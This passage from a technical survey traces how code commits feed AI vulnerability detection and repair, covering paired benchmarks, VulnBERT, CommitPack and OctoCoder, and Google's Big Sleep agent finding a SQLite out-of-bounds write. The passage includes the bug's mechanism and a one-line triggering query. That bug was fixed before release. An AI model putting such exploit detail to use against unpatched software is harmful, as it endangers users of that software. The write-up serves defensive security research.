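Claude Opus 4.8 was usually right when it gave the two versions different answers, but it gave them the same answer in four out of five pairs. For 37 of the 68 models, the researchers could not distinguish the number of correct pairs from the number of reversed pairs. Older scores were misleading because a model could do well by flagging nearly everything, which is mostly why GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets.

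The models may still contain useful information about the patch despite their low scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its answer. They analyzed pairs of nearly equal length separately because patched functions are usually longer. The probe ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious in 78% of these pairs, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. But when a patch had removed code instead of adding it, the probe was close to chance. It may mostly have learned that code with extra checks has often been patched.

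Some pairs are also unfair tests because they omit code needed to identify the bug. For example, `parse_name` alone doesn't show that `copy_bytes` fails to check the destination's size, or that `name` has room for 64 bytes. Ding and colleagues recommend giving detectors more of the surrounding program. Nobody has measured how well people do on Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs.

Phoenix, a system of several cooperating agents, scored much higher. As Wang and Huang (2026) describe in *Security Is Relative*, it extracts the relevant code, writes a specification of how safe code should behave, and checks the function against it. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that it got 64% of PrimeVul's 435 released test pairs right. Wang and Huang examined 97 of its false alarms and concluded that 17 pointed to real security concerns in code that developers had already patched. Fixes can be incomplete, so code labeled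 safe in a pair may still be vulnerable.

Extra training has had mixed results. Seven open models that other developers had tuned for security scored between −3 and 4 points on Cichoń and Dmitruk's adjusted measure, no better than guessing. They also report results on another set of pairs, where both the verdict and the explanation had to be right. A small model tuned with reinforcement learning scored 21.1% on that test, while a similar-sized model without that training scored 7.5%.

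Papers were still using PrimeVul in late 2026, including *Reva* (2026) and *SBVUL* (2026). *SBVUL* could retrieve the repositories for 414 of PrimeVul's test pairs, and 43% of those pairs came from TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. Scores on the full set depend heavily on how well a detector handles those three projects. *SBVUL* limited each project to ten pairs in its own test.

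### Spotting the commit that introduces a bug

A detector can find a bug more easily from a code change than from a finished function. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used the Linux kernel's "Fixes:" tags to link fixes to the commits that introduced the bugs. Her dataset has 125,183 such records, of which only 158 have a CVE number. Beale counted somewhat more tagged fixes, perhaps because Qu's program accepted only commit identifiers of at least 12 characters. On average, a bug was in the kernel for 2.1 years before someone fixed it.

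Qu then built VulnBERT, which estimates the risk that a new commit introduces a vulnerability. It combines CodeBERT, a small language model for code, with 51 hand-chosen features, such as whether a change takes a lock without releasing it. She trained it on commits up to 2023 and tested it on commits from 2024. VulnBERT caught 92.2% of the bad commits and flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. CodeBERT alone caught 89.2% but flagged 48.1% of the safe ones, probably because it had learned shortcuts such as treating every large change as dangerous.

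A diff can help reveal a bug by showing what was removed. For example, a 2006 commit removed a call that released an object but kept the call that claimed it, causing a memory leak that lasted 19 years. The finished function contains no sign of the removed call.

VulnBERT's results are not directly comparable with the paired tests. Qu reports one bug for which the model rated the introducing commit at 83.8% risk and the fix at 12.4%, but two such commits usually share much less text than the two halves of a PrimeVul pair. Her figures also imply that the test had about as many bad commits as safe ones. She reports that 98.7% of the flagged commits were bad. If only one commit in ten were bad, the same error rates would lower this to about 90%, which would still be useful. Some of the "safe" commits from 2024 may also contain bugs that nobody has found yet.

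### How much repair and detection have in common

The early repair models did not have to detect whether code contained a bug. Tufano and colleagues trained theirs only on methods that a developer had changed, and VRepair relies on a person or another tool to find the vulnerability. A model could do quite well at repair by adding a plausible length check to every function it receives. It would repair `parse_name`, and then perhaps add a second check to the repaired version. As a detector, it would flag both the buggy and the fixed version in every pair. A model can therefore succeed at repair and fail paired tests, even if both tasks depend on some of the same knowledge.

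There is better evidence that repair and detection share the skill of finding the faulty line. When Chen and colleagues stopped marking the vulnerable line, VRepair's score on Big-Vul fell from 21.86% to 10.99%. In *Jointly Learning to Repair Code and Generate Commit Message*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also trained a Java repair model to label each line as buggy or not, using diffs to count the lines that a fix removed or rewrote as buggy. The share of exact repairs rose from 3.21% to 8.33%. Learning to find faults helped the model fix them, although it only had to find the fault in a method that was sure to contain one.

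A model can be useful for variant analysis without doing well on the paired test. It can learn what kind of mistake to look for from the seed commit, and what functions like `copy_bytes` do from the repository. Even a model that flags both versions of `parse_name` would probably also flag `parse_note`, and a person or another program could then determine which of the flagged functions lack the length check.

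## Commits enter language-model training, 2022 to 2023

Most of the models in the previous section were trained on the code before and after a fix, but not on the developer's commit message. In 2022 and 2023, researchers began training larger models on whole commits, including the messages. They also stopped selecting only bug fixes, so the training data included commits that added features, renamed variables or updated version numbers.

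In *CommitBART*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) collected 7.99 million commits from popular GitHub projects in seven programming languages. They used these to train PLBART, a model that had already learned to fill gaps in code, on six new tasks. In one, the model generated the commit message from a code change, and in another it generated the new code from the old code and the message. In the other four, it learned to fill gaps in commits or to represent related inputs similarly.

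To see what each task contributed, the researchers removed the tasks one at a time. They fine-tuned each resulting version for several jobs, including writing updated code from the old code and a message, and deciding whether a commit was a security fix.

| Training before fine-tuning | Updated code exactly right | Security fixes, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PLBART, no commits | 16.17% | 92.63% |
| Commits, gap filling only | 17.78% | 94.06% |
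| Commits, all six tasks | 24.69% | 95.25% |
| All tasks except writing messages | 23.92% | 93.84% |
| All tasks except writing new code | 20.16% | 94.50% |

Training the model only to fill gaps in commits did little to help it update code. Training it directly to update code helped much more. Training it to write commit messages had less effect on code updates, but removing that task caused the largest drop in recognising security fixes, though only of 1.4 points. The security test was also fairly easy. Judging by the scores, about half of its commits were security fixes, whereas such fixes are rare in a real project's history.

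### Four terabytes of commits

A year later, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) released CommitPack in *OctoPack*. It contains 57.7 million commits in 350 programming languages and takes up almost 4 terabytes. They started from a public archive of GitHub activity up to 2016 and removed commits with unsuitable licences or uninformative messages such as "update". For each remaining commit, they downloaded the changed file as it was before and after the commit. They kept only commits that changed a single file, so that each message would describe only that file's change. This rule excludes every fix that spans several files.

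About half of CommitPack's 1.9 million repositories are also in The Stack, a widely used collection of GitHub code. The Stack contains a snapshot of each repository, while CommitPack can contain the same file many times, once for each change. JSON and XML data files and plain text make up 31% of CommitPack's volume, and C code makes up 5%.

For fine-tuning, Muennighoff and colleagues selected a much smaller set of about 2 gigabytes, CommitPackFT. They wanted messages that read like instructions, so each had to start with a suitable verb, such as "Fix" or "Add". The old and new code together could not exceed 768 tokens. They also dropped messages that gave a bug or issue number. Śliwerski and colleagues had used those numbers to find fixes, but "Fix bug 53284" doesn't tell a model what to change if it can't open the bug database.

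GPT-4 classified about 20% of the Python commits in CommitPackFT as bug fixes. The dataset's Hugging Face page shows a commit that is not a bug fix, in which the developer replaced random points in a plotting script with a noisy sine curve. The commit message is "Change to sin() function with noise".

Muennighoff and colleagues ran their main experiments on StarCoder, an openly available code model with 15.5 billion parameters. According to *StarCoder* (2023), the model's pretraining data already included 7.7 million single-file commits, about 4% of the total, along with source files, discussions of bugs and other material.

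A commit often changes a few lines in a long file, and the developers wanted to limit the compute used to teach the model to copy the rest. For 80% of the commits, they therefore kept only the changed part of the file and up to 32 lines on either side. They also kept a random half of the commits that changed only one or two lines. The fix to `parse_name` adds two lines, so it would have had a 50% chance of passing this filter.

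### One commit, three predictions

StarCoder's developers wrote each commit as one continuous text: the old code, then the message, then the new code. Special markers show where each part starts. With labels in place of the markers, the invented fix would look like this:

```text
OLD CODE
int parse_name(struct message *m, struct record *r)
{
    size_t len = read_u16(m);
    return copy_bytes(m, r->name, len);
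}

MESSAGE
Reject names that don't fit in the name field

NEW CODE
int parse_name(struct message *m, struct record *r)
{
    size_t len = read_u16(m);
    if (len > sizeof(r->name))
        return -1;
    return copy_bytes(m, r->name, len);
}
```

During pretraining, a model like StarCoder predicts each token from the ones before it, and the loss measures how badly it does. Leaving out the markers, the loss for one commit is a sum of three terms:

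loss = −log P(old code) − log P(message | old code) − log P(new code | old code, message)

Each term is itself a sum over tokens, because the logarithm of a product of token probabilities, like the one for Tufano and colleagues' model, is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

The old-code term trains the model to write the function with the bug still in it. This is ordinary code prediction, except that the marker before the code indicates that a change follows.

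The message term resembles diagnosis. The model has to predict "Reject names that don't fit in the name field" after seeing only the faulty function, and it will do better if it detects that nothing compares `len` with the size of `name`. CommitBART's message task was easier because the model's input included the change it had to describe.

The new-code term resembles repair because the model has the faulty function and a description of the change, and must write the length check in the right place.

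Reading the terms as diagnosis and repair is an inference from the order of the text. The published experiments on StarCoder do not measure what each term taught the model, and the terms probably do not separate the two skills cleanly, because many commit messages contain no diagnosis. *CommitBench* (2024) cites a study of five open-source projects in which an average of 44% of commit messages needed improvement. A silent fix might say only "Tidy length handling in parse_name". After such a vague message, the model has to infer the bug while it writes the new code, so training only on the new-code term would probably teach some diagnosis as well as repair.

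The message is also short, making up about one word in fifteen in CommitPackFT. But the changed lines and the message can add more to the loss than their length suggests, because harder-to-predict tokens add more and most of the new code is an easy copy of the old. Suppose the model gives each of 40 copied tokens a probability of 0.99, and gives the `if` that starts the new check a probability of 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the 40 copied tokens add a total of 0.4 to the loss, while the `if` adds 2.3.

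The format has a further drawback for variant analysis. If `parse_note` is within 32 lines of the fix, it may appear in both the old and the new code with its bug unfixed. The model is then trained to fix `parse_name` while copying the same mistake in `parse_note`. Detection datasets labeled overlooked variants as safe for the same reason. Because every commit contains a change, the format also provides no examples of code that a developer inspected and decided to leave alone.

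### What StarCoder could repair

To test repair, Muennighoff and colleagues created HumanEvalFix from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with solutions and tests. They put a bug into each solution by hand in each of six languages, for a total of 984 bugs. For example, one function looks for two numbers that are close together, and the buggy version subtracts them without taking the absolute value. The model gets the buggy function and its tests, and the repaired function has to pass them all. The scores below are the share of bugs that a model fixed on a single attempt.

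| Model | Python | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, plain instruction | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| StarCoder, commit format | 32.7% | 30.5% |
| OctoCoder, StarCoder fine-tuned on commits and chat | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| WizardCoder, fine-tuned on instructions made with OpenAI's models | 31.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4 | 47.0% | 47.8% |

These scores are dated, since current models are far more capable, but StarCoder's two results are still worth comparing because they came from the same weights. Its average score was more than twice as high with the commit format as with the plain instruction. For the plain instruction, the prompt contained the faulty function and a request such as "Fix bugs in has_close_elements". The commit format presented the function as old code and the request as the commit message, and StarCoder then generated the new code.

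The request identifies which function has a bug but not what the bug is, so StarCoder had to find the bug as well as fix it. BigCode, the research project behind StarCoder and OctoPack, uses the same wording in an example prompt for a smaller model trained on commits.

StarCoder could use the commit format only because it had seen commits with those markers in training. But its repair skill may have come mostly from ordinary source files, where it could learn what correct code looks like, while it learned from commits that a corrected version comes after the last marker. Testing this would require training a second model of the same size on the same data without the commits.

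One function returned the cube of a number although its tests clearly required the square. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, responded that the function seemed to work fine, while OctoCoder changed the exponent from 3 to 2 in 6 of its 20 attempts. Across the Python problems, OctoCoder fixed 42.0% of the bugs that involved a wrong operator, such as `==` instead of `<`, but only 24.4% of those where code was missing, as in `parse_name`. It did worst, at 16.9%, on bugs that required removing code, whereas DeepDebug's successful fixes had mostly been deletions.

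### Were the commits critical?

OctoCoder came out of a comparison in which Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder on several data mixtures and measured how well each version followed a plain instruction to fix the Python bugs. The chat data came from OASST, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and only 2.5% of the selected examples contained code. One mixture added 5,000 xP3x coding tasks, taken from existing datasets, and another added 5,000 commit examples from CommitPackFT.

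| Fine-tuning data | Python bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| Chat | 23.1% |
| Chat and tasks written by StarCoder itself | 24.9% |
| Chat and xP3x | 28.4% |
| Chat and commits | 30.4% |
| Chat, commits and xP3x | 30.9% |
| A smaller, hand-picked set of chat and commits | 27.2% |

The paper concludes that CommitPackFT was "critical" for the improvement in repair, probably because about a fifth of it is bug fixes. The scores support a weaker claim, since chat alone accounts for 14.4 of the 21.7 points gained by fine-tuning with chat and commits. The chat data contains almost no code, so it can't have taught StarCoder much about bugs and more likely taught it to do what the prompt asked.

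Adding commits to the chat data raised the score by another 7.3 points, while adding xP3x instead raised it by 5.3. The 2-point difference amounts to about three of the 164 problems. Each mixture has one score and no margin of error, so it's hard to know whether a second run would have ranked them the same way. The hand-picked set, which also contained commits (453 of them), scored 3.2 points below the random selection and 1.2 points below the mixture with xP3x. Using fewer, different examples therefore changed the score more than replacing commits with xP3x did.

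WizardCoder is further evidence that a model could do well without CommitPackFT. Its developers had fine-tuned it on instructions generated with OpenAI's models, and it did slightly better than OctoCoder on Python but slightly worse on average. The commits may still have been the better choice for a project like BigCode, which wanted data that anyone could use commercially, because OpenAI's terms restricted using its models' output to train competitors.

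The more serious problem is that all the mixtures started from the same StarCoder. Commits made up 4% of its pretraining data by size, or about 40 billion of its trillion tokens if their share of tokens was the same. Even the version fine-tuned only on chat had therefore been trained on commits, so the comparison can't show how a model without any would have done. The best mixture in the paper, which combined all four kinds of data, fixed 31.4% of the Python bugs, while StarCoder without fine-tuning fixed 32.7% when prompted in its own commit format.

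### A model trained only on commits

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on commits alone, using CommitPack and the design of SantaCoder, an earlier BigCode model with 1.1 billion parameters. After selecting six languages and leaving out long files, they had 35 billion tokens. They trained on these almost four times, for a total of 131 billion tokens, which took 32 graphics processors about two weeks.

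The resulting model, SantaCoderPack, fixed an average of 3.3% of the HumanEvalFix bugs when prompted in the commit format. The original SantaCoder, trained on ordinary code and prompted with a plain instruction, did about as well, so training on commits had brought no visible benefit for repair.

One explanation the paper offers is that SantaCoderPack had to divide its limited capacity among six languages, while SantaCoder had learned only Python, JavaScript and Java. This could explain why SantaCoderPack scored lower on Python (3.2% against 7.1%). But the same limit applied to JavaScript, where SantaCoderPack scored slightly higher (4.9% against 4.2%).

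The other possible explanation is that 1.1 billion parameters are too few. Size must matter, and StarCoder was 14 times larger. But it had also trained on a trillion tokens, most of them not commits, so its success in the commit format doesn't show how much was due to size and how much to more varied training.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that size wasn't the only obstacle. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the original SantaCoder on CommitPackFT to write out all the new code, as in the commit format, and another to write only the changed lines, each with its line number.

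| Model with 1.1 billion parameters | Python | JavaScript | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code only | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Commits only | 3.2% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary code, then commits, writing all the new code | 3.8% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary code, then commits, writing only changed lines | 9.9% | 9.7% | 10.0% |

A model of this size could therefore fix about 10% of the bugs in each language when it didn't have to copy the surrounding code. Copying may also have hurt SantaCoderPack. StarCoder's developers had trimmed most commits to the area around the change, but the only length limit Hugging Face describes for SantaCoderPack's training data is that the old and new code had to fit into 8,192 tokens together. A one-line fix could include hundreds of unchanged lines in both the old and new code.

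The table also suggests that adding commits to ordinary code works better than replacing ordinary code with them, though most of that advantage comes from Java when the models had to write all the new code. All these scores are so low that a handful of problems can change the comparison. The null result is good evidence that commits alone are not enough for a small model, but it shows little about how much they add to the training of a large one.

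### Leaving the input out of the loss

Developers who fine-tune a model to follow instructions often mask the loss on the input, so the model still reads the request but is trained only to predict the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with the mixture of chat and commits. The model's score for repairing Python bugs fell from 30.4% to 29.8%, a difference of one problem in 164. It became slightly better at writing new functions, but its score for explaining existing ones fell from 35.1% to 31.2%.

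It's tempting to conclude that the diagnosis term contributes nothing to repair, but the experiment didn't test that term. For fine-tuning, the researchers had rewritten each commit as a question and an answer. The question gave the message first and the old code second, and the answer was the new code. With the loss on everything, the model was therefore learning to predict:

1. the message, before seeing any code
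2. the old code, given the message
3. the new code, given both.

A model doesn't have to diagnose the bug to predict the message "Reject names that don't fit in the name field" if it hasn't seen `parse_name`. Masking removed the loss on both that message and the old code. A fair test would keep StarCoder's original order and mask only the loss on the message.

The experiment's small scale is another limit. OctoCoder's fine-tuning took 35 steps and 2.2 million tokens, compared with roughly 40 billion tokens of commits in StarCoder's pretraining. It also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, although Muennighoff and colleagues saw no significant difference when they trained all the weights. Such brief training can bring out an ability that a model already has, such as rewriting a function on a plain-English request, but it's much less likely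 to build an ability to recognise bugs, or to reveal which part of a commit had built that ability during pretraining.

CommitBART's ablation is closer to the right experiment because it removed whole tasks from a longer stage of training on millions of commits. Training the model to write commit messages helped a little with updating code and somewhat more with recognising security fixes. But CommitBART was a small model that was given both the old and new code when it wrote a message, so its results may not carry over to StarCoder's format.

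Later developers have often concentrated on predicting the new code. Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, fine-tuned models to edit Python and computed the loss only on the code after the commit. They found CommitPackFT's examples rather short, averaging 29 lines in the Python subset they used, and collected newer commits averaging 119 lines. Training on both sets worked best. *Seed-Coder* (2025), from ByteDance, describes using commits on a much larger scale, with about 100 billion tokens of pretraining data made from 74 million commits. The model gets the commit message and some relevant files, and predicts which files to change and how. StarCoder's successor, StarCoder 2, replaced commits with pull requests and issues, which usually contain more explanation.

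## Big Sleep and the SQLite bug, 2024

Big Sleep, an agent built by Google Project Zero and the AI lab Google DeepMind, received commits in its prompt, whereas StarCoder and the other models in the previous section learned from commits during training. In October 2024, starting from a recent SQLite commit that its team had given it, Big Sleep found a previously unknown vulnerability in SQLite, a database engine that many other programs include. Project Zero believes this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory bug in widely used software.

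### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Project Zero began in mid-2023 with a particular focus on automating variant analysis. (The researchers hoped to take naps while it worked.) Glazunov and Brand (2024) wanted a language model to work as a human security researcher does, by guessing where a bug might be, testing the guess and trying again. They gave the model four tools:

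- a code browser, which shows the source code of a function and the places that use it
- a Python interpreter, for calculations and for generating complicated inputs
- a debugger, which runs the target program on a chosen input and shows what happens inside it
- a reporter, which the model uses to announce success or give up.

In Naptime, the model has to produce an input that crashes the target program, and when it reports success, a separate program checks whether the crash happened. Flagging almost every function, as many detectors did in the paired tests, would therefore not count as success. Naptime also runs the model many times from scratch, because Glazunov and Brand found that a single run was an inefficient way to explore several ideas.

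They tried the system on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs from Meta. The original version of the test gave a model the whole source file and required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. These are average scores on its buffer overflow problems, where 1 is perfect:

| Setup | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.02 |
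| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Each model had the same weights throughout, so the improvement came from the tools, the room to reason and the extra attempts, though the test doesn't separate their effects. Some other scores were too high because, in a harder set of memory problems, models could often crash the program by failing a simple input check unrelated to the intended bug. When Glazunov and Brand removed this check, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

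Even without such shortcuts, the test was much easier than real security research. Every program was short, contained a bug, and took its input in an obvious way. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that a large part of security research is finding the right places to look.

### Starting from a commit

The team chose variant analysis for its first large experiment on real software partly because a past fix indicates where to look. Google Project Zero argues that a known bug removes much of the ambiguity from the task, because the search can start from a concrete theory: "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere". Without a past fix, someone looking for a vulnerability in a large program must first choose a component and a kind of mistake to look for.

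The team also had a practical reason. Attackers kept exploiting variants, and existing automatic tests were evidently not catching them.

The researchers chose SQLite because Team Atlanta, a group in a US government contest for automated security tools, had found a bug there earlier in 2024, and they wanted to see if they could find a more serious one. Their procedure was simple:

1. Collect a number of recent commits from SQLite's repository.
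2. Remove trivial changes and changes to documentation by hand.
3. Put a commit's message and diff into the agent's prompt.
4. Ask the agent to search the current code for related problems that might still need fixing.

This procedure doesn't limit the seed commits to security fixes, or even to bug fixes. The team called the experiment variant analysis, but some of the seeds may not have fixed anything. The people running the experiment chose the commits, whereas Anthropic's Claude later searched the history of Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files, by itself.

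### A column numbered −1

SQLite supports virtual tables, which look like ordinary tables in a query but get their rows from program code. One of them, `generate_series`, produces numbers, so `generate_series(1,10,1)` acts as a table containing the numbers from 1 to 10. Before SQLite reads a virtual table, it calls a function that works out which of the query's conditions can save time. For `generate_series`, this function is `seriesBestIndex`.

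For each condition, SQLite stores the number of the column it applies to in a field named `iColumn`. Column numbers start at 0. A condition can also apply to the rowid, a number that identifies a row and isn't one of the listed columns. SQLite gives these conditions the special column number −1.

`seriesBestIndex` keeps notes about the conditions in an array, a row of numbered slots in memory. Slots 0, 1 and 2 are for the columns `start`, `stop` and `step`. To find the right slot, the function subtracts 1 from the column number:

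| Column | Column number | Slot |
|---|---|---|
| rowid | −1 | −2 |
| `value` | 0 | handled separately |
| `start` | 1 | 0 |
| `stop` | 2 | 1 |
| `step` | 3 | 2 |

The array has no slot −2, but C does not prevent a program from writing to it. The write goes to the memory just before the array. The invented `parse_name` had the same kind of bug, except that it wrote past the end of a field.

SQLite's developers had included an assertion, a testing check that stops the program if the slot number isn't 0, 1 or 2, but the release build leaves it out. In the release build that the Big Sleep team tried, the stray write replaced half of a memory address that the function needed on its next pass through the loop. The program would then read from the wrong place, and the team judged that an attacker could probably exploit this.

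The function had once handled the rowid correctly. According to the project's public history, SQLite (2024), that changed on 22 August 2024, when a developer extended `generate_series` to make use of conditions on the `value` column. Simplified and with new names, the relevant lines were:

```c
/* Before 22 August: skips both rowid (-1) and value (0) */
if (column < START) continue;
slot = column - START;

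/* After 22 August: deals with value, but lets rowid through */
if (column == VALUE) {
    /* new code for conditions on value */
    continue;
}
slot = column - START;
```

The old comparison protected the array from −1 but did not refer to the rowid, which probably made it easy to replace by accident. The same August commit needed another correction in March 2025, for comparisons with non-integer values.

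SQLite's developers fixed the array bug on 9 October 2024, the day Project Zero reported it and before the bug had appeared in an official release. They put the old comparison back around the new code. It was a silent fix, because they described the bug in the commit message only as "a problem in the generate_series() extension". They did name the August commit that caused it, much like a "Fixes:" tag in the Linux kernel.

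### From the seed commit to the crash

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and a seed commit from 4 June 2024. SQLite's record of that commit shows a large diff that changed the query planner, the full-text search and some test code. The main change was to how SQLite handles conditions that appear in several branches of an OR. The original commit message described this as an improvement, and a developer later edited the message to add that the commit fixed a reported problem.

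The agent guessed from the diff that SQLite might still mishandle some conditions on virtual tables, and it picked two planner functions to examine. After reading more code, it set a breakpoint, a marker where the debugger pauses the program, and ran a modified version of a test from the seed commit. The program stopped with the error "no such module: tcl" because the test relied on a virtual table that the agent's copy of SQLite did not include.

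The agent looked for available virtual tables, found several, including one that lists files, and chose `generate_series`. It then tried to write a query that would send a problematic condition through the planner. The planner calls `seriesBestIndex` for queries on `generate_series`, and the assertion failed in that function.

Until then, the agent had been vague about what kind of "incorrect constraint handling" it was looking for. Google Project Zero compares the run to the work of a human researcher who starts with one idea, thinks of others along the way, and eventually triggers a slightly different bug.

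The agent's explanation improved once it had a crash to study. It traced the failure to `iColumn`, recognised that a condition on the rowid would set it to −1, and wrote a query to trigger exactly that case:

```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The program crashed again, and the agent submitted a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to SQLite's developers. The agent had mixed up the column numbers of `stop` and `step` in its reasoning, but this made no difference. Its evidence was a failed assertion in a test build, and the team analyzed what the write would do in a release build.

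### How much the seed contributed

SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reported that the agent started from a recently patched vulnerability and looked for a similar one. Willison (2024), in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, concluded that language models are great at pattern matching, so giving them a description of an old vulnerability is a good way to find new ones. This case is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true in general.

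The seed commit corrected the planning of certain queries, and neither version of its message mentions security. The array bug did not exist when the developer made that commit on 4 June. `seriesBestIndex` still skipped the rowid then and continued to do so for another eleven weeks, so even a perfect search for variants that day would have found nothing wrong with that line. Google Project Zero calls the bug only loosely related to the seed, and adds that this often happens in manual variant analysis too, because understanding one bug leads a researcher to others.

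The seed did direct the agent to the part of SQLite that passes conditions to virtual tables, which helps considerably in a large program. The diff may also have contained a more specific hint. It shows part of the function that does for full-text search what `seriesBestIndex` does for `generate_series`, and this code treats a negative column number as the rowid. A careful reader could have asked whether every other virtual table did the same. But the agent's published reasoning from before the crash never mentions this code.

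The model's training also helped. In some runs, the agent looked up which virtual tables were available, but it often wrote tests with `generate_series` without looking anything up. The researchers said it seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did. Gemini can't have memorised the fix, because nobody had written it yet, but it could have learned about SQLite from source code, manuals, forum posts or old commits, and we can't tell which from this case.

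The team published highlights from one successful run and no success rate, which doesn't show how much the seed commit contributed. To measure that, the team could have run the same agent many times with this seed, with unrelated SQLite commits and with no commit, and counted how often it found the bug. The failed test also makes the seed's effect harder to judge, because the agent might have stayed with the original test table if its copy of SQLite had included that table.

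The case therefore shows that a model given a past commit can find a real vulnerability, but not how much the commit helped. The June commit was in the prompt, so Gemini would have had access to it even if its training data had excluded it.

### Why fuzzing missed the bug

A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs, often by randomly changing existing ones, and checks for crashes. Developers had been fuzzing SQLite for years, so the Big Sleep team investigated why nobody had found a bug that a single short query could trigger.

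Fuzzing missed the bug partly because of the harnesses, the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests. The harness for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, did not include `generate_series`. Another harness contained a copy of `seriesBestIndex` from before the August change. A third setup would have tested the same program that the agent used, but apparently few people ran it.

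The team then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on that program, after making sure that AFL's starting examples contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL did not find the bug in 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on one processor core. The team tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, but concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from a query very close to one that triggers the bug.

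AFL keeps an input for further changes if it reaches code that earlier inputs did not. Google Project Zero found that reaching new code was an unreliable guide to this bug, probably because a condition on the rowid passes through the same lines of `seriesBestIndex` as an ordinary condition on `start`. AFL therefore could not detect that an input was close to triggering the bug until the program crashed.

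The comparison was not very demanding. As the team acknowledged, AFL is poorly suited to SQL, since most random changes produce text that SQLite rejects before planning a query. The team also did not report how much computing the agent had used, so the 150 hours of fuzzing cannot be compared with it. The team thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as Big Sleep.

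### Big Sleep's later record

Google published much less about how Big Sleep made its next discoveries, and did not describe any of them as variant analysis. In July 2025, *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) announced that the agent had found another SQLite vulnerability, CVE-2025-6965, which until then only attackers had known about. A Google spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* said the company's threat analysts had seen signs of a planned attack but could not identify the vulnerability. Their colleagues used these limited clues and Big Sleep to isolate it.

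The search therefore began with information about an attack. Google may also have given the agent old SQLite fixes, but the company refused to share details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

In August 2025, Google announced 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* names the video software FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick among the affected projects. Google initially withheld the technical details to give developers time to fix the bugs.

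Not all developers welcomed the agent's reports. One report concerned FFmpeg's code for decoding video from Rebel Assault II, a 1995 game. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, FFmpeg's maintainers questioned whether a company as rich as Google should search volunteers' code for bugs without supplying fixes.

By 2026, Google was running Big Sleep and CodeMender, another of its agents, every 24 hours over all changes to Chrome (*Stronger with every update*, 2026). In May, this system stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) explains that Big Sleep is prompted to review new commits and write a test case for any bug it finds. Qu built VulnBERT for the same task, which is not variant analysis.

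The August commit would have been a fairly good seed for finding the SQLite bug, because an agent reviewing it would have seen the old comparison removed in the diff. The June seed contained no trace of that change. Project Zero did not report whether the August commit was among the seeds in its 2024 experiment.

Groß also tested something close to the team's 2024 caveat about specialised fuzzers. He compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Both checked new V8 code automatically from April to September 2026.

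| Reports about V8 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of bug | 441 | 316 |
| Classified as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The last row is the most useful, because many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates and many of Big Sleep's concerned harmless configuration problems. By this count, Big Sleep had moved slightly ahead of a good specialised fuzzer. The tools also complemented each other, as only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. Groß considers this an underestimate, and the overlap was about 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. He did not compare the tools' costs, because nobody had tuned either system to find bugs cheaply.

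The Chrome team has a separate agent system, built in early 2026, that makes more direct use of past fixes. The team later gave it a knowledge base with every known Chrome CVE and the browser's entire Git history, to extend the models' reasoning beyond their training data. With those records, the agent could search for variants of any past Chrome vulnerability, but Google has not published how many bugs the history helped to find. The system seems to have found its most striking example, a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years, before the team added the knowledge base.

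## Pull requests as large-scale training data, 2025 to 2026

While Google's agents read commits in their context, other developers kept using commits as training data. By 2025 they wanted models that could find and fix a problem anywhere in a large project, and CommitPack's single-file commits were poor training for that. SWE-bench, a widely used test of this skill, gives a model a project's repository and a real GitHub issue, which is a user's bug report or request. The model's change must then pass the project's tests. The repositories in SWE-bench contain 3,010 files on average, and a typical fix changes only 1.7 of them, according to *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

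A pull request keeps the files changed in a fix together, whereas Tufano and colleagues' method pairs separate them. It also often links to the issue that reported the bug. CommitPackFT excluded commits that cited an issue number, but Zhu and colleagues looked up the issue and added its text to the training example, so the example starts with a description of the problem, roughly as a real repair does.

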